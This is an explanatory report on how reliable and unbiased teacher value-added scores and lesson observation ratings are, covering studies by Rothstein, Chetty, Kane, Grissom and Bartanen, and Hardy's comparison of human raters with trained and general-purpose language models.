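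In Florida, a regression on last year's score gave more stable results than models that subtracted last year's score from this year's, with year-to-year correlations 0.10 to 0.14 higher in elementary school and about 0.23 higher in middle school. True differences between teachers can't depend on the model, so McCaffrey and colleagues suspect that the extra stability arises because some teachers always get stronger pupils than a single earlier score shows. The more stable model may therefore not be the better one, though a district could reasonably assume it is. Unadjusted class averages would probably be very stable too, because teachers tend to get similar pupils every year.

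Changing the test had no such consistent effect. Florida's pupils took two mathematics tests, one of which counted towards school grades. Pupil-level noise made up about 30 percent of the variation in teachers' scores on that test and 43 percent on the other, but the test with the more stable scores from year to year differed by district.

Rankings also differ between subjects. In New York, the same teachers' mathematics and English scores correlated at 0.64 to 0.70 in fourth grade and 0.51 to 0.56 in fifth. Even at a correlation of 0.7, if scores follow a bell curve, only 56 percent of the teachers in the bottom fifth in one subject are also in the bottom fifth in the other. Some of this difference is real, since a teacher can be better at teaching mathematics than English.

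### Teachers' "effects" on height

Bitler and colleagues ran value-added models using pupils' height, which no teacher can plausibly change, in place of test scores. The heights came from yearly fitness assessments of more than 360,000 fourth and fifth graders in New York City's schools from 2007 to 2010. In a common type of model that does not separately account for luck that affects a whole class, teacher effects on fourth graders' height had a standard deviation of 0.22, or about two-thirds of an inch. The standard deviations for mathematics and English were 0.29 and 0.26.

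The researchers found little sign that schools were assigning taller or faster-growing children to particular teachers. About one school in ten appeared to sort pupils into classes by height, while more than six in ten appeared to sort them by earlier mathematics results. A teacher's estimated effect on height in one year also did not predict her estimated effect the next year. The correlations ranged from −0.17 to 0.00, compared with around 0.5 for mathematics.

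Chance differences between individual pupils could not explain the result either. The researchers randomly shuffled pupils among teachers 499 times and reran the model each time. The height effects from the shuffled classes had a standard deviation of about 0.05, far below the 0.22 from the real ones, so something was affecting whole classes in particular years. Careless measurement may be part of the explanation, but a similar pattern appeared in a national sample of young children measured by trained assessors.

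The researchers then added a term for the luck of each class in each year. In the formula for reliability, this puts another variance in the denominator:

r = τ² / (τ² + κ² + s²)

The new symbol, κ, is the standard deviation of luck that affects a whole class. For the teacher with 25 pupils in the earlier example, a κ of 0.10 lowers the reliability from 0.69 to 0.53. Adding this term to the model reduced teachers' estimated effect on pupils' height to zero. In a version where a teacher's effect can change over time, the estimated effect on height was 0.03 to 0.06, no larger than in the shuffled data. The estimated effects on mathematics and English shrank but remained at 0.09 to 0.20.

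*Can a teacher really impact student height*, a Brookings article by the study's researchers, rejects some critics' claim that the study proves all value-added scores invalid. Its warning is about the one-year models that many districts use, which count chance differences between classes as the teacher's effect. The better model needs data from several years of classes and cannot detect an improvement that lasts only one year.

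### The case for using a noisy score

Defenders of value-added scores accept that the scores contain errors but ask what districts would use instead. Any way of sorting teachers into categories will misplace some of them, because every measure of performance is imperfect (Goldhaber and Loeb, 2013, *What Do We Know About the Tradeoffs Associated with Teacher Misclassification*). The Center for American Progress' *When the Stakes Are High, Can We Rely on Value-Added* notes that experience and degrees, the usual basis for pay, are poor guides to effectiveness. Brookings' *Evaluating Teachers* argues that ignoring value-added scores typically makes personnel decisions less reliable, and that the scores are about as reliable as the measures other fields use for high-stakes decisions.

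McCaffrey and colleagues' figures support the comparison with other fields. The measured performance of salespeople, university faculty and baseball players generally correlates at 0.2 to 0.7 across months or years. Even for piece-rate textile workers, the correlation falls from 0.9 between consecutive weeks to about 0.55 over longer periods. These figures are a good reason not to expect a fair measure of teaching to be steady. They are a weaker justification for dismissing teachers over their scores, because test gains are only a proxy for what a school wants, whereas sales are what a salesperson's employer wants.

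A noisy score can still improve decisions on average. McCaffrey and colleagues calculated the effect of a district keeping only the top three-fifths of its teachers. If the district knew exactly who they were, average effectiveness would rise by 0.04 standard deviations of pupils' test scores. Using one-year scores would lose 47 percent of that gain in elementary schools and 38 percent in middle schools. Two-year scores would lose about a third in elementary schools and about a quarter in middle schools.

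So even one-year scores would achieve more than half of the possible gain, but the total gain is small for a policy that removes two teachers in five. The gain would be larger where teachers differ more. The Florida figure implies that lasting effects have a standard deviation of only about 0.06. With New York's standard deviation of 0.09 to 0.20, perfect knowledge would raise the average by about 0.06 to 0.13.

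These gains are averages over many teachers, so the errors in individual scores largely cancel out, but a single teacher's score keeps its full error. Kane and Staiger found that three-quarters of the teachers at the 25th percentile in a single year were below average over their careers. The score can therefore help a district decide where to send its coaches, and ignoring it would leave many pupils with weak teachers. But if the district dismissed 1,000 teachers with that score, about 250 of them would be average or better over their careers, and the district could not tell from the score which ones they were.

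## Does a value-added score measure the teacher or the pupils she was given?

On average, a value-added score mostly measures the teacher, provided that the model controls for pupils' earlier test scores. When researchers checked scores against the results of new pupils, roughly 85 to 100 percent of the predicted difference between teachers appeared. They still disagree about where in that range the true figure is. Scores that are right on average can still be badly wrong for a teacher who gets unusual pupils every year.

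When schools form classes, principals consider a child's ability and personality, parents ask for particular teachers, and some teachers specialise in certain kinds of pupil. A value-added model can adjust only for recorded differences between pupils, so a teacher who gets children with unrecorded difficulties every year will score too low every year.

Kane, McCaffrey and colleagues (2013) found in *Have We Identified Effective Teachers?* that some teachers in six large districts received their school's highest- or lowest-scoring pupils year after year. A value-added model can adjust for those scores, but not for unrecorded differences that go with them.

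Chance error shrinks as a district adds years of data, but the effect of repeated assignments does not. With enough years, a teacher's score settles at

v + u

where v is her true effect, as before, and u is the lasting advantage or handicap that her pupils bring and the model misses. Researchers have spent more than fifteen years trying to find out how large u is.

### Rothstein's test

A teacher cannot influence what her pupils learned before they met her. In *Teacher Quality in Educational Production*, the economist Jesse Rothstein (2010) used this fact to test three widely used value-added models. Using data from North Carolina, he estimated the "effects" of fifth-grade teachers on their pupils' gains in fourth grade. If the models' assumptions about class assignment were right, there should have been no such effects. He found large ones, and all three models failed the test.

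The likely reason is that schools use what they learn about pupils in fourth grade when they form fifth-grade classes. This can distort scores because pupils rebound. A girl who scored 0.20 too low in fourth grade because she had a bad test day will probably return to her usual level in fifth. A model that subtracts last year's score gives her new teacher credit for the whole 0.20. A regression with a weight of 0.8 on last year's score predicts a score 0.16 too low for her, so the teacher still gets that much credit. A teacher with many such pupils will look better than she is, and a colleague whose pupils were lucky last year will look worse.

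A model can fail the test without being biased, however. Suppose a school assigns pupils to fifth-grade classes using only their fourth-grade scores. Pupils with high scores will often have made large gains in fourth grade, so the fifth-grade teacher of the top class will appear to have caused gains they made before she taught them. But a model that controls for fourth-grade scores accounts for the only thing the school used to assign pupils, and its estimate of her effect in fifth grade can still be correct. *Assessing the "Rothstein Falsification Test"*, a study from the research firm Mathematica, found large false effects of future teachers in simulations even when pupils were randomly assigned to classrooms.

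Rothstein's test can therefore detect sorting but not measure how much it distorts the scores. To measure that, researchers had to assign pupils to teachers at random.

### Assigning classes by lot

In the first such experiment, reported in 2008, Kane and Staiger randomly assigned teachers to 156 classrooms within Los Angeles schools. Teachers' earlier value-added scores predicted their new classes' average growth without detectable bias, but a sample this small could miss a moderate bias.

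The Measures of Effective Teaching project, which the Gates Foundation funded, repeated the experiment on a larger scale in six districts, including New York City, Dallas and Memphis. In 2009–10, Kane and colleagues rated each teacher using her value-added score, marks for videos of her lessons and a pupil questionnaire. They combined the three to predict how much her next pupils would learn. The following year they randomly assigned classes among teachers of the same grade and subject in the same school, so only chance could give one teacher easier pupils than another.

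Many schools did not stick to the assignments. If the lottery gave a pupil a teacher rated one unit higher, the teacher she actually had was on average only 0.29 units higher. The figure was 0.74 in Dallas and 0.16 in New York, and in Denver the lottery made no detectable difference to the ratings of the teachers pupils had. The researchers corrected for this with a method called instrumental variables, which in simplified form divides the lottery's effect on pupils' results by its effect on the rating of the teacher they actually had. For example, if being assigned a teacher rated one unit higher raised results by 0.28, the corrected effect would be 0.28 / 0.29, or about 0.97.

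The study's estimate was 0.955, so nearly all of the predicted difference between teachers appeared in the results of pupils randomly assigned to them. The estimate was 1.04 in mathematics and 0.70 in English. When the researchers rated teachers on value-added scores alone, it was 1.15, which is also statistically indistinguishable from 1.

This is good evidence that the scores reflect something teachers do, but weaker evidence that bias is negligible. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.71 to 1.20, so a bias of 15 or even 25 percent would fit the data. The English estimate is even less precise, with an interval from 0.28 to 1.11.

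The experiment's results also depended on how the scores were calculated. When the researchers rated teachers without adjusting for pupils' earlier scores or backgrounds, only 23 percent of the predicted difference appeared. When they adjusted for both but did not shrink the value-added scores, 43 percent appeared. A district that publishes unshrunken scores may therefore rank its mathematics teachers in the right order but make the gaps between them look more than twice as large as they are.

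Kane and colleagues found mixed results on the disputed question of which pupil characteristics to adjust for. Adjusting for the average characteristics of a class appeared to remove some real differences in teaching quality, because the better teachers within a school tended to have the stronger classes. They recommended against it for comparisons within a school. They could not determine from their data whether to adjust for an individual pupil's poverty or race.

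The researchers also could not test comparisons of teachers in different schools, because they could not move teachers or pupils between schools. Pupils may sort themselves among schools quite differently from how principals assign them to classrooms. This gap is serious because states and districts use the scores to compare teachers across schools as well as within them.

### Following teachers who change schools

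Economists have used the moves teachers make on their own as a substitute for assigning them by lottery. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I*, studied more than 2.5 million pupils and 18 million test results from 1989 to 2009 in New York City, though they did not name the district at the time.

Their method compares one year's pupils in a grade with the next year's. Suppose a school has three fourth-grade teachers, and one with a value-added score of 0.20 is replaced by one with a score of −0.10. The fourth-grade teachers' average score falls by 0.10. If the scores measure what teachers cause, the next group of fourth-graders should do 0.10 worse than the last. If they do only 0.08 worse, the teachers did not cause a fifth of the predicted difference. Economists call that share forecast bias. The researchers calculated each teacher's score from other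 years, so that the pupils in the comparison did not also determine the prediction.

Parents can choose a school for its reputation, but few will move a child at once because one teacher has left, so the method avoids much of the usual sorting. It assumes that schools don't happen to receive better-prepared pupils in the same year they gain better teachers.

Chetty and colleagues estimated a forecast bias of 2.6 percent, with an upper limit of 9.1 percent. A simpler model that controlled only for a pupil's own earlier scores had a bias of about 5 percent, which was also indistinguishable from zero. Without earlier scores, the bias exceeded 40 percent. They also matched the school records to parents' tax returns to check whether family income and similar facts would have changed the predictions. No district's model includes these facts, but leaving them out added at most 0.3 percent to the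 bias. Children of richer parents did get slightly better teachers, but the link disappeared once the model controlled for the previous year's test scores.

*Validating Teacher Effect Estimates Using Changes in Teacher Assignments in Los Angeles* (Bacher-Hicks, Kane and Staiger, 2014) used the same method and also found no bias. It partly filled the gap left by the lottery experiment by showing that teachers' scores in one school correctly predicted their effects in another. However, those teachers chose to move and may not be typical.

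### What Rothstein and Chetty still dispute

Rothstein (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers: Comment*, repeated the New York analysis on North Carolina's schools and at first got almost the same answer. He then tested the assumption behind it by replacing pupils' results under the new teachers with their results from the year before, which those teachers could not have affected. The slope should have been zero, but it was 0.14. This suggests that when a school's teachers improved, its pupils had often arrived better prepared. After he allowed for this, the share of the predicted difference that appeared in pupils' results fell to about 0.89.

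Rothstein also objected to how Chetty and colleagues handled missing data. They left out teachers who had no score from other years, about 16 percent of the teacher observations in New York. With every classroom included, his preferred estimate was about 0.85.

| Evidence | Share of the predicted difference that appeared | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery in six districts | 0.96 | 0.71 to 1.20 |
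| Teacher turnover, New York City | 0.97 | 0.91 to 1.04 |
| Teacher turnover, North Carolina, same method | 1.03 | 0.99 to 1.07 |
| North Carolina, allowing for pupils' earlier scores | 0.89 | 0.86 to 0.92 |

In *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers: Reply to Rothstein*, Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2017) argue that Rothstein's check would fail even if their method were sound. Value-added scores are calculated from past test results, so the same lucky year can raise both a teacher's score and the pupils' earlier results. When they excluded teachers who had taught the same pupils the year before, the slope relating the two in New York fell from 0.17 to 0.05 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Their main estimate hardly changed. Rothstein also had to assume scores for teachers whose scores were missing, and they show by simulation that this pushes the estimate down. In schools with no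 missing scores, they found no forecast bias in New York, Los Angeles or North Carolina. Rothstein considers those estimates too imprecise to settle the matter.

The reply deals well with the check based on test scores, but it is less convincing on Rothstein's other finding that improvements in North Carolina's teaching staff coincided with changes in pupils' poverty, race and ethnicity, none of which comes from a test. Chetty and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in New York, using parents' income among other things, and did not find it. Both may be right about their own data, in which case the method works better in some places than in others.

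The argument also reached the courts. Chetty testified for the plaintiffs in *Vergara v. California*, a case against the state's job protections for teachers, and Rothstein for the defence. Houston's school district later retained Friedman as an expert in the lawsuit over its own scores.

Even so, the estimates differ little. Chetty and colleagues point out that, by every estimate from teacher turnover, including Rothstein's, teachers caused at least 86 percent of the differences in scores. They consider the remaining dispute unimportant for deciding whether using the scores would help pupils on average, and they are right about that. If forecast bias is 10 percent, choosing teachers by their scores achieves 10 percent less than expected.

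The findings of all these studies may not hold when the scores carry consequences. The New York data end in 2009, before most states attached consequences to the scores. Chetty and colleagues warn that high-stakes use could make the scores less informative, because people would change their behaviour to raise them. A teacher who knows that a certain kind of pupil will lower her score has a reason to avoid such pupils, and a principal can help a favourite teacher by assigning her an easier class.

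### How wrong one teacher's score can be

A forecast can be right on average while many individual scores are wrong. Rothstein's formula for the share that appears, which he calls λ (lambda), makes this clear:

λ = (V(v) + C) / (V(v) + V(u) + 2C)

V(v) is the variance of teachers' true effects, V(u) is the variance of the lasting bias, and C is the covariance between the two, which is negative if better teachers tend to get pupils who lower their scores. Suppose principals often give their best teachers the most difficult children, so that the correlation between v and u is −0.3. If the standard deviation of u is 30 percent of that of v, λ is exactly 1 and forecast bias is zero, although hardly any teacher's score is free of bias. The good teachers' true effects are larger than their scores, and this offsets the errors across the whole group.

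Chetty and colleagues accept that their method does not measure the bias in individual scores, and say this bias could be even larger than Rothstein believes. They want new experiments to measure it directly. Rothstein's estimates depend on the unknown correlation between the bias and teachers' true effects. If λ is 0.85, the variance of the bias is 18 percent of the variance of true effects when the correlation is zero, and about 32 percent when it is −0.3, the value one earlier study found.

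In the example used for chance error, true teacher effects have a standard deviation of 0.15. Rothstein's lower figure implies a bias with a standard deviation of about 0.06. With one class of 25, the bias is smaller than the standard error of 0.10. With three years of data, the standard error falls to just under 0.06, so the lasting bias matters at least as much as chance error.

The bias will be much larger than 0.06 for some teachers. If it follows a bell curve, about one teacher in twenty has a bias of more than 0.12 in either direction. If pupils lower a truly average teacher's score by 0.12 every year, her chance of a "well below" rating under Houston's cut-offs is about 21 percent with one class and 53 percent with three, with pupil-level luck as the only random error. A district that waits for more data before judging her is therefore more likely to misrate her.

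Rothstein calculated how such errors would affect a list meant to identify the worst tenth of teachers. Even without chance error, more than a quarter of the teachers listed would not belong there, and with the negative correlation the proportion would be more than a third. Under his milder assumption about bias, adding realistic chance error to three years of scores raises the proportion to nearly half. He had to assume values for the true effects because nobody has observed them, but he used a moderate estimate of the bias.

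### Which teachers are most at risk

The teachers most at risk of an unfair score are those whose pupils differ from others every year in ways the data don't record. Rothstein gives the example of a teacher known for success with very advanced or very delayed children.

A model that records only whether a child is an English learner treats a newcomer who speaks no English like a classmate who is almost fluent. A teacher who regularly gets the newcomers will score lower if they progress more slowly on the test than the average English learner, and higher if they progress faster. The same problem affects teachers of pupils with disabilities, because one yes-or-no entry may cover both a mild speech difficulty and a condition that disrupts every lesson. Controlling for the category protects teachers whose pupils are typical of it but does little for a specialist who gets the hardest cases.

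Another problem is that very high achievers have little room to improve their scores. A pupil who answered 49 of 50 questions correctly last year can improve by only one, however much she learns. A model can allow for this by predicting small gains for top scorers, but it cannot detect learning that the test doesn't cover. An outstanding teacher of a gifted class will therefore tend to look average, and one careless mistake by each pupil could make the teacher look poor.

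One unusual pupil affects a teacher's score more in a small class. If an unrecorded family crisis lowers one child's result by 0.50, her teacher's average falls by 0.05 in a class of ten and by 0.02 in a class of 25. If this happens once, it is bad luck, but it becomes bias when a school regularly gives the same teacher a small class because its pupils need extra help, as schools often do in special education.

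### Do pupils benefit later in life?

Even an unbiased score might measure only skill at preparing pupils for a test. In a second study, *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II* (2014), Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff used the tax records to follow New York's pupils into adulthood. Pupils whose teachers had high value-added scores were more likely to attend college, earned more and were less likely to have children as teenagers. The researchers estimated that replacing a teacher in the bottom 5 percent with an average one would raise the lifetime income of a single class by about $250,000 in present value, or about $10,000 a pupil in a class of 25.

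More ordinary differences between teachers have modest effects. One year with a teacher one standard deviation better raised the share of pupils in college at age 20 by 0.82 percentage points and raised pupils' earnings at age 28 by about $350 a year, or roughly 1 percent.

The college result has better support than the earnings result. Chetty and colleagues estimated the effect on college attendance a second way, from teacher turnover, and got 0.86 points, close to their first figure. Their earnings estimate comes from comparing pupils of different teachers after statistical adjustment, and they describe the assumption this requires as very strong. Also adjusting for parents' characteristics reduced the earnings estimate from $350 to $286.

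Rothstein doubts both. North Carolina's data don't include earnings, so he looked at high-school graduation and college plans instead. Using the New York method, he found that a better teacher raised the share of pupils planning to attend college by 0.60 percentage points. Adjusting further for pupils' characteristics cut this to 0.36. When he used teacher turnover to estimate the effects and allowed for earlier test scores, he could not distinguish any of the long-term effects from zero.

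His turnover estimate for college plans, 0.41 points, does not rule out an effect. Chetty and colleagues observe that its margin of error includes both zero and the New York figure. They also reject the adjustment for earlier scores, for the reason they gave in the dispute over bias. High value-added teachers probably improve their pupils' chances of reaching college, but the lifetime-income figure is too uncertain to count for much in decisions about teachers' jobs.

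### What test scores leave out

Teachers also affect pupils in ways a state test does not measure. In the lottery experiment, some pupils took harder tests that asked them to explain mathematical ideas or write about what they had read. A teacher whose rating predicted a gain of one unit on the state test raised results on these tests by about 0.7 units. Her pupils were also more likely to say they enjoyed her class, though the ratings were partly based on a pupil questionnaire.

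*Teacher Effects on Complex Cognitive Skills and Social-Emotional Competencies* (Kraft, 2019) used the same random assignments to estimate how much teachers differed in their effects on pupils' performance on open-ended tasks, their effort and perseverance, and their belief that ability can grow. The differences were large and only weakly related to value-added scores. Teachers who raise state test results also tend to raise results on harder tests, but most of what makes one teacher better than another at developing these other skills does not appear in her value-added score.

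Behaviour and attendance show the same pattern. In a 2018 study of ninth-graders in North Carolina, the economist Kirabo Jackson measured teachers' effects on absences, suspensions, course grades and whether pupils repeated the year. These effects were only weakly correlated with the same teachers' effects on test scores, and they better predicted whether pupils would finish high school. A teacher who persuades teenagers to keep coming to school may do them more good than a colleague with a higher value-added score.

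Better statistics cannot correct this, because the test data do not contain the missing effects. Jacobs and Wallach describe teacher effectiveness as something nobody can observe directly, so that any measure of it depends on a decision about what to count. Districts could add attendance, behaviour or grades to the formula, but teachers award the grades and help decide who is suspended, so these measures would be easy to manipulate once jobs depended on them.

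### The two professional associations

In an April 2014 statement, the American Statistical Association warned that value-added models typically measure correlation, not causation, and do not directly capture what teachers contribute beyond test scores. It did not reject the models. It noted that in most studies teachers account for 1 to 14 percent of the variation in pupils' test scores, and argued that most opportunities for improvement lie in the wider school system.

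The first warning was too broad even then, because the lottery experiments had already shown that value-added scores predict teachers' effects on pupils, at least within schools. The 1 to 14 percent range is sound but easy to misread. A standard deviation of teacher effects of 0.15, as in the example, accounts for only about 2 percent of the variation in pupils' test scores (0.15 squared). The percentage is small because pupils in the same class differ so much from one another, and a change of teacher can still make a difference to them.

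The American Educational Research Association was stricter in November 2015, when it set eight technical requirements for using the scores to evaluate teachers. Among other things, a system must use several years of data from enough pupils, report the error in each score and never use the scores alone. There must also be evidence that its scores are valid for their particular use, so a state cannot rely on the New York results alone. Chetty and colleagues used a richer model than most states do, in a district where the scores did not yet decide anyone's career. They also tested the model's average accuracy, whereas a state that wants to dismiss teachers needs to know how often its own model is wrong about an individual.

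## Does a human observer or a language model rate lessons more fairly?

Neither human observers nor language models are clearly fairer. Human observers give Black teachers and men lower ratings than their other results would predict, and even trained experts often disagree about the same lesson. When a model is trained on experts' ratings, its ratings can match an expert's more closely than a second expert's do, and on one large set of American mathematics lessons such models showed less racial bias than the human raters. But these models learn from experts' ratings, so nobody can count on them to correct a prejudice that most raters share. General-purpose language models, given only a rubric and a transcript, have produced much more uneven results.

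### Lower ratings for Black teachers and men

In Tennessee, principals and their deputies carry out more than 90 percent of lesson observations. Grissom and Bartanen analysed eight years of ratings from these observations, from 2011–12 to 2018–19, in *Potential Race and Gender Biases in High-Stakes Teacher Observations*. White teachers scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than Black teachers (about 0.09 points on the state's five-point scale), and women scored 0.30 standard deviations higher than men (about 0.18 points). Black men had the lowest ratings, about half a standard deviation below white women.

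These gaps could reflect real differences in teaching rather than group bias. To check, Grissom and Bartanen compared teachers with similar experience, degrees and value-added scores for both pupils' test results and their attendance. Black teachers scored about as well as white teachers for test results and better for attendance, so these scores did not explain their lower ratings, and a gap of 0.14 remained. Men had somewhat lower test-based scores than women, which explained part of their lower ratings but left a gap of 0.23.

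Grissom and Bartanen say this evidence is consistent with bias but does not prove it, because observers may notice good teaching that affects neither test results nor attendance. The case for bias is stronger for race than for gender. They calculate that even a large hidden difference in teaching quality would not explain the race gap. A large difference could explain the gender gap, but a small or medium one would not.

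Even a tenth of a point can decide which side of a cut-off a teacher falls on. When the researchers added the unexplained gaps back to the observation ratings, 6 percent of Black teachers and 9 percent of men moved up a level in the overall rating. At the lowest level, which can lead to dismissal or denial of tenure, 18 percent of Black teachers and 33 percent of men moved up.

### How much the pupils explain

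An observer sees the pupils as well as the teacher, and an attentive class makes any lesson look better. Shanyce Campbell and Matthew Ronfeldt examined this in 2018 using ratings from the Measures of Effective Teaching project. According to Chalkbeat's *How bias happens*, they found that teachers with more Black, Hispanic, male or low-achieving pupils received lower ratings. A 25 percent increase in Black or Hispanic pupils lowered a teacher's rating by about the difference between a first-year and a second-year teacher.

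The pattern held when schools assigned pupils to teachers at random, so it can't be because weaker teachers got those classes. Differences in pupils fully accounted for the lower ratings of Black teachers in that project, where the ratings had no consequences for anyone's job.

In Tennessee, differences between pupils explain much less of the gap between Black and white teachers' ratings. Black teachers there get more pupils with low scores, poor attendance or past suspensions than white colleagues in the same school. Adjusting for these differences reduced the gap from 0.17 to 0.14 where fewer than a quarter of a Black teacher's colleagues were Black, and from 0.09 to 0.05 where between a quarter and a half were.

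The racial make-up of the staff mattered more. Black teachers scored about 0.20 below white colleagues in schools where they were a small minority, but the gap disappeared or reversed in schools where most teachers were Black. Teachers also scored slightly higher, by 0.03, when the observer was of their own race, which was more often the case for white teachers. Together, the factors Grissom and Bartanen measured explained about half of the race gap in schools without a Black majority. They explained only about 15 percent of the gap between men and women, mostly through the fact that men more often teach grades and subjects with low ratings. Men did not score higher when the observer was male.

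Evidence from other places is mixed. In Chicago, another research team found that the race gap disappeared when they compared teachers in the same school, and found no benefit from having an observer of one's own race. A study of a North Carolina district found that teachers did benefit from having an observer of their own race or gender. The size and causes of the bias seem to depend on the district, so a correction that works in one may fail in another.

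One proposed remedy is to adjust observation ratings for the pupils in the class, as many value-added models do with test scores. Like adjusting test scores for poverty, this can hide weaker teaching in disadvantaged classes. It would also leave much of the gap in Tennessee in place.

### How well trained raters agree

Bias is easier to find when raters otherwise agree, but they often disagree. Michael Hardy of Stanford University studied ratings from about 300 fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics classrooms in four American school districts. The 63 raters had a background in mathematics, passed a certification exam and met regularly to keep their standards aligned. They scored videos on 13 items of a rubric for mathematics teaching, such as how well the teacher explains ideas and responds to pupils' errors.

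*All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2024) reports that the correlation between two raters' scores ranged from 0.19 to 0.47 across items and averaged about 0.31. It also estimates the reliability of a single rating, which depends on how much scores vary with the lesson, the part of the lesson and the rater. This reliability was 0.15 for teachers' explanations and no higher than 0.25 for any item.

More ratings help, as more years of data do for value-added scores. If one rating has reliability R, the average of n ratings by different raters in different lessons has a reliability of

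n·R / (1 + (n − 1)·R)

If a single rating has a reliability (R) of 0.15, the average of four ratings has a reliability of 0.41 and the average of ten has a reliability of 0.64. Tennessee's teachers receive about three observations a year, usually from two people. Combining many rubric items into one rating should also make that rating more reliable, but it won't remove the effect of a principal's general liking for a teacher. Grissom and Bartanen found that principals favoured teachers they had hired themselves.

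Observation ratings and growth scores also often identify different teachers as effective, and the two are only weakly correlated in Tennessee's composite rating. Developers who train a model to imitate observers are therefore using ratings that are noisy, probably biased and only loosely related to what pupils learn.

### From a recording to a rating

Most systems begin with a recording of the lesson. A person or a speech-recognition program transcribes it, and the developers divide the transcript into segments, often the same length as those human raters score. The model scores each segment on every item of the rubric, and the scores are then combined for each lesson or teacher.

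Developers can get these scores in two ways. They can prompt a general-purpose language model with the rubric, the transcript and perhaps a few scored examples. Or they can train a model on thousands of segments that experts have scored, adjusting it until its predictions come close to the experts' ratings. Hardy's trained models, which he calls encoders, convert each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then learn which patterns in those numbers go with high and low ratings.

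In *Automated Evaluation of Classroom Instructional Support with LLMs and BoWs* (2023), Jacob Whitehill and Jennifer LoCasale-Crouch had a model label individual utterances, then estimated the score for the whole session from the labels. This lets a teacher see which of her remarks affected the score. The highest correlation with human ratings across 72 experiments was 0.48, but picking the best of so many results means some of it may be luck.

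A transcript leaves out tone of voice, gestures and whatever is on the board. Twenty minutes of hard, silent work by pupils will look almost empty. Some transcripts don't show who is speaking, so a model may credit the teacher with a pupil's explanation.

### Hardy's trained models

Hardy trained five encoders on the mathematics lessons and tested them on lessons held out of training. On all 13 items, the encoders agreed with a randomly chosen human rater more closely than a second human did. The average correlation was about 0.45, compared with 0.31 between humans.

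Human raters each bring their own quirks to every lesson they score. A model trained on dozens of raters learns roughly the average score they would give, which is usually closer to any one rater's score than another rater's score is.

The lead mostly disappeared when Hardy applied a stricter test. He asked whether the ratings reflected lasting differences between teachers, and estimated reliability the same way for the models' ratings as for the humans'. The table shows both tests for the four items he examined most closely.

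| Rubric item | Agreement between two humans | Agreement between encoder and human | Reliability of a human rating | Reliability of an encoder rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's explanations | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Imprecise mathematical language | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Response to pupils' errors | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Pupils' questions and reasoning | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

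Across all 13 items, overall reliability was 0.106 for the encoders and 0.114 for the humans. The encoders were more reliable than the humans on eight items but had zero reliability on three. For teachers' explanations, the encoders' scores agreed well with human scores on individual segments but did not distinguish one teacher from another. Hardy suspects that the encoders had learned speech patterns common in highly rated lessons that have little to do with explaining. The transcripts he gave them did not mark who was speaking.

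He also checked whether humans and models were responding to the same quality in a teacher. For this he compared a human's rating of one lesson with a model's rating of a different lesson by the same teacher, and corrected the correlation for noise:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(R₁ × R₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the human and model ratings. For responses to pupils' errors, they are 0.13 and 0.10, so even if both raters tracked exactly the same quality, their ratings of different lessons would correlate at only about 0.11, the square root of R₁ × R₂. A low raw correlation therefore doesn't prove that a model is measuring the wrong thing. After a correction that divides the raw correlation by this square root, encoders and humans seemed to respond to the same quality on most items. But dividing by such small numbers can greatly exaggerate a chance result, so this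 is only weak evidence that they do.

Hardy also tested ratings that other researchers obtained by prompting ChatGPT in 2023. Those ratings correlated with the human raters' at only 0.04 to 0.12, and their overall reliability was 0.007. They are now mainly historical evidence of how poorly an early general model did on a task where trained models did well.

In a later study, *Measuring Teaching with LLMs*, Hardy (2025) had the encoders rate lessons on 25 items from two rubrics, one for mathematics and one for teaching in general. On the general rubric, the best models' ratings had correlations above 0.65 with experts' ratings. In aggregate, the models' ratings also aligned with teachers' value-added scores, and generally more closely as training went on.

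The link did not hold for individual items. On some, it weakened even as the models came closer to the human raters. Hardy concludes that perfect agreement with experts may be the wrong goal for a system meant to predict what pupils learn. The item results are also a problem for feedback, because a teacher can't do much with an overall score. She needs to know whether to work on her explanations or her questions, but the evidence from pupils' results is weakest for individual items like these.

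### Racial bias in raters and models

To look for racial bias, Hardy estimated how severe each rater was, human or machine, after allowing for the quality of the lesson and the difficulty of the item. He did this separately for Black and white teachers:

difference = leniency towards Black teachers − leniency towards white teachers

A fair rater has a difference of about zero, and a negative difference means the rater treats Black teachers more harshly. The calculation assumes that true quality is unrelated to race, so a real difference in quality between the groups in this sample could look like bias.

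The ChatGPT models rated Black teachers more harshly on most items. *All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025), the published version of the study, reports an average difference of −0.62 on a standardised scale. Hardy suggests that the models may be sensitive to features of African-American English, which appeared less often in their training data. This is plausible, but the study did not test it directly.

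Some human raters were also biased on certain items, in either direction. The encoders showed much less bias than the humans overall, which is the best evidence here that a machine can be fairer. But on one item that human raters also struggled to apply, all five encoders were biased against Black teachers. Fewer than 1 percent of the training ratings on that item were in the top category, so the models probably learned from chance features of a handful of lessons.

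Hardy's human raters were outside experts watching videos, not principals judging people they had hired, worked with and perhaps quarrelled with. Replacing principals with a machine might therefore reduce bias by more than his figures suggest, but so might replacing them with outside experts.

### Why a biased model can agree well with raters

A model can copy a bias without anyone telling it a teacher's race. Suppose a human rating has three parts:

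rating = q + b·g + e

Here q is the true quality of the lesson, b is a bias that all raters share, g is 1 if the teacher is Black and 0 if she is white, and e is one rater's own error. Training pushes the model towards the average rating that humans give to lessons with similar transcripts:

prediction = expected quality + b × probability that the teacher is Black, given the transcript

The individual errors, e, largely cancel out over many raters, but the shared bias, b, stays. If the transcript contains no clue to race, the bias lowers all predicted scores equally. If dialect or anything else in the transcript gives a clue, the model predicts lower scores for Black teachers.

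Lesson transcripts often include pupils' words as well as the teacher's. If human observers mark teachers down for having struggling pupils, a model trained on their ratings can learn to treat hesitant answers as a sign of poor teaching.

Agreement with human raters won't reveal the problem. The share of the variation in ratings that comes from the bias is

b² × p × (1 − p)

where p is the proportion of Black teachers and b is in standard deviations. In Tennessee, p is about 0.11. If the whole unexplained gap of 0.14 were a bias that raters share, it would account for only 0.2 percent of the variation. Yet a gap of that size is enough to keep 18 percent of the lowest-rated Black teachers from moving up a level.

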